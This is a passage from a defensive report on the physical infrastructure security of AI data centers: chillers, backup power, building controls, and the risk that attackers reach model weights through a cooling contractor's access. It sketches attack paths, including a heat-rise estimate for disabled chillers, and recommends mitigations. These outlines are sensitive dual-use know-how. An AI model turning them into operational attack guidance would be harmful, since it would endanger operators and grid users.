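AI developers also shouldn't rely on obscurity, the hope that attackers won't find or understand a system. Industrial companies long assumed that their unusual equipment and protocols would protect them. Today anyone can search for that equipment. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), produced with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, counts nearly 20 million OT-related devices visible on the public internet. AI clusters are even less obscure, since much of their software,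 including Ray and vLLM, is open source.

### Cooling and power in AI data centers

An AI data center also contains its own operational technology (OT). NIST's definition of OT includes building automation and systems that monitor the physical environment or control access to buildings. In a data center, these systems run pumps, chillers, battery backups, generators and electrical switches. Chillers produce the cold water that cools the servers, and BuzzArena's *Microsoft alerte sur des infrastructures critiques impossibles à mettre à jour* notes that the hardware overheats quickly without them.

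How quickly the cooling water warms depends on its volume. Suppose a rack of accelerators produces 120 kilowatts of heat and its share of the cooling loop is 200 litres. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water warms by about 0.14 degrees Celsius per second, or 20 degrees in less than two and a half minutes. This estimate ignores the heat that pipes and metal absorb, and a large tank of cold water would give staff more time. Still, an attacker who can switch off the chillers may be able to halt a cluster without access to its servers.

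The accelerators would normally survive, because they slow down or switch off when they get too hot. Damage to the electrical equipment could take longer to repair. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid at the wrong moments. Backup batteries are also vulnerable. In 2022 the security company Armis disclosed flaws in widely used APC Smart-UPS devices, some of which accepted firmware without properly checking who made it.

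Suddenly stopping a cluster can also affect people outside the data center. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia made dozens of data centers switch to backup power at almost the same time, suddenly cutting demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. Grid operators kept the system stable, but an attacker who could repeatedly switch several large clusters on and off might cause more disruption.

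Attackers can also reach data through the building's controls. In 2013, thieves used credentials from a refrigeration contractor to break into the American retailer Target and steal about 40 million payment card numbers. If a cooling supplier has remote access to the same network as the cluster's BMCs, attackers could use that access to reach the weights.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that "there is a lot of stuff in our critical infrastructure that's unpatchable", and named the firmware in chillers and ventilation systems, as TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches* reports. He added that all of it was on the internet.

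Recent attacks support Nadella's general warning, though he gave no figures and exaggerated in saying that all of this equipment is online. An operator can put chillers on a separate network. Dagens PS reports that hackers attacked the refrigeration systems of shops in eight European countries in 2026, mostly older systems with weak passwords. It also cites a count of 3,800 internet addresses through which outsiders can reach Swedish control systems, about 2,000 of which had no visible protection beyond a username and password. Operators could remove much of this danger by changing passwords and closing connections, even where they can't install a patch.

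Nadella also expected more outages, because attackers now exploit flaws so quickly that companies install patches without enough testing. Microsoft had just had an outage that began with an update, though not a rushed patch. According to NDTV Profit's *Satya Nadella Calls Microsoft Outage Result Of 'Perfect Storm' Of Events*, an update in July introduced a defect into network gateways. The defect caused a failure only in November, when traffic shifted and about 14 percent of the relevant server capacity was already unavailable for another reason. At the peak, more than 80 percent of the affected gateway servers stopped responding. Waiting two weeks before installing the update would not have revealed the defect, so an operator also needs a way to keep working when an update fails months later.

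Patching slowly, as industrial operators do, is easier to justify for chillers than for accelerators. A chiller may stay in use for 20 years, a bad update could stop the cooling, and its controller contains no secret worth $200 million. The operator should therefore keep these controllers on their own network, allow suppliers to connect only for agreed work, and make sure staff can run pumps and chillers locally. Developers that rent their data centers have to write these requirements into the contract, because the building's owner usually controls the equipment.

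The connection between the cooling system and the cluster needs particular care. Software that assigns training jobs may use temperature readings to avoid overheated racks, which creates a link much like the one at Hatch. If that link carries data only from the cooling system to the cluster, an intruder or a faulty update in the cluster cannot stop the pumps through it.
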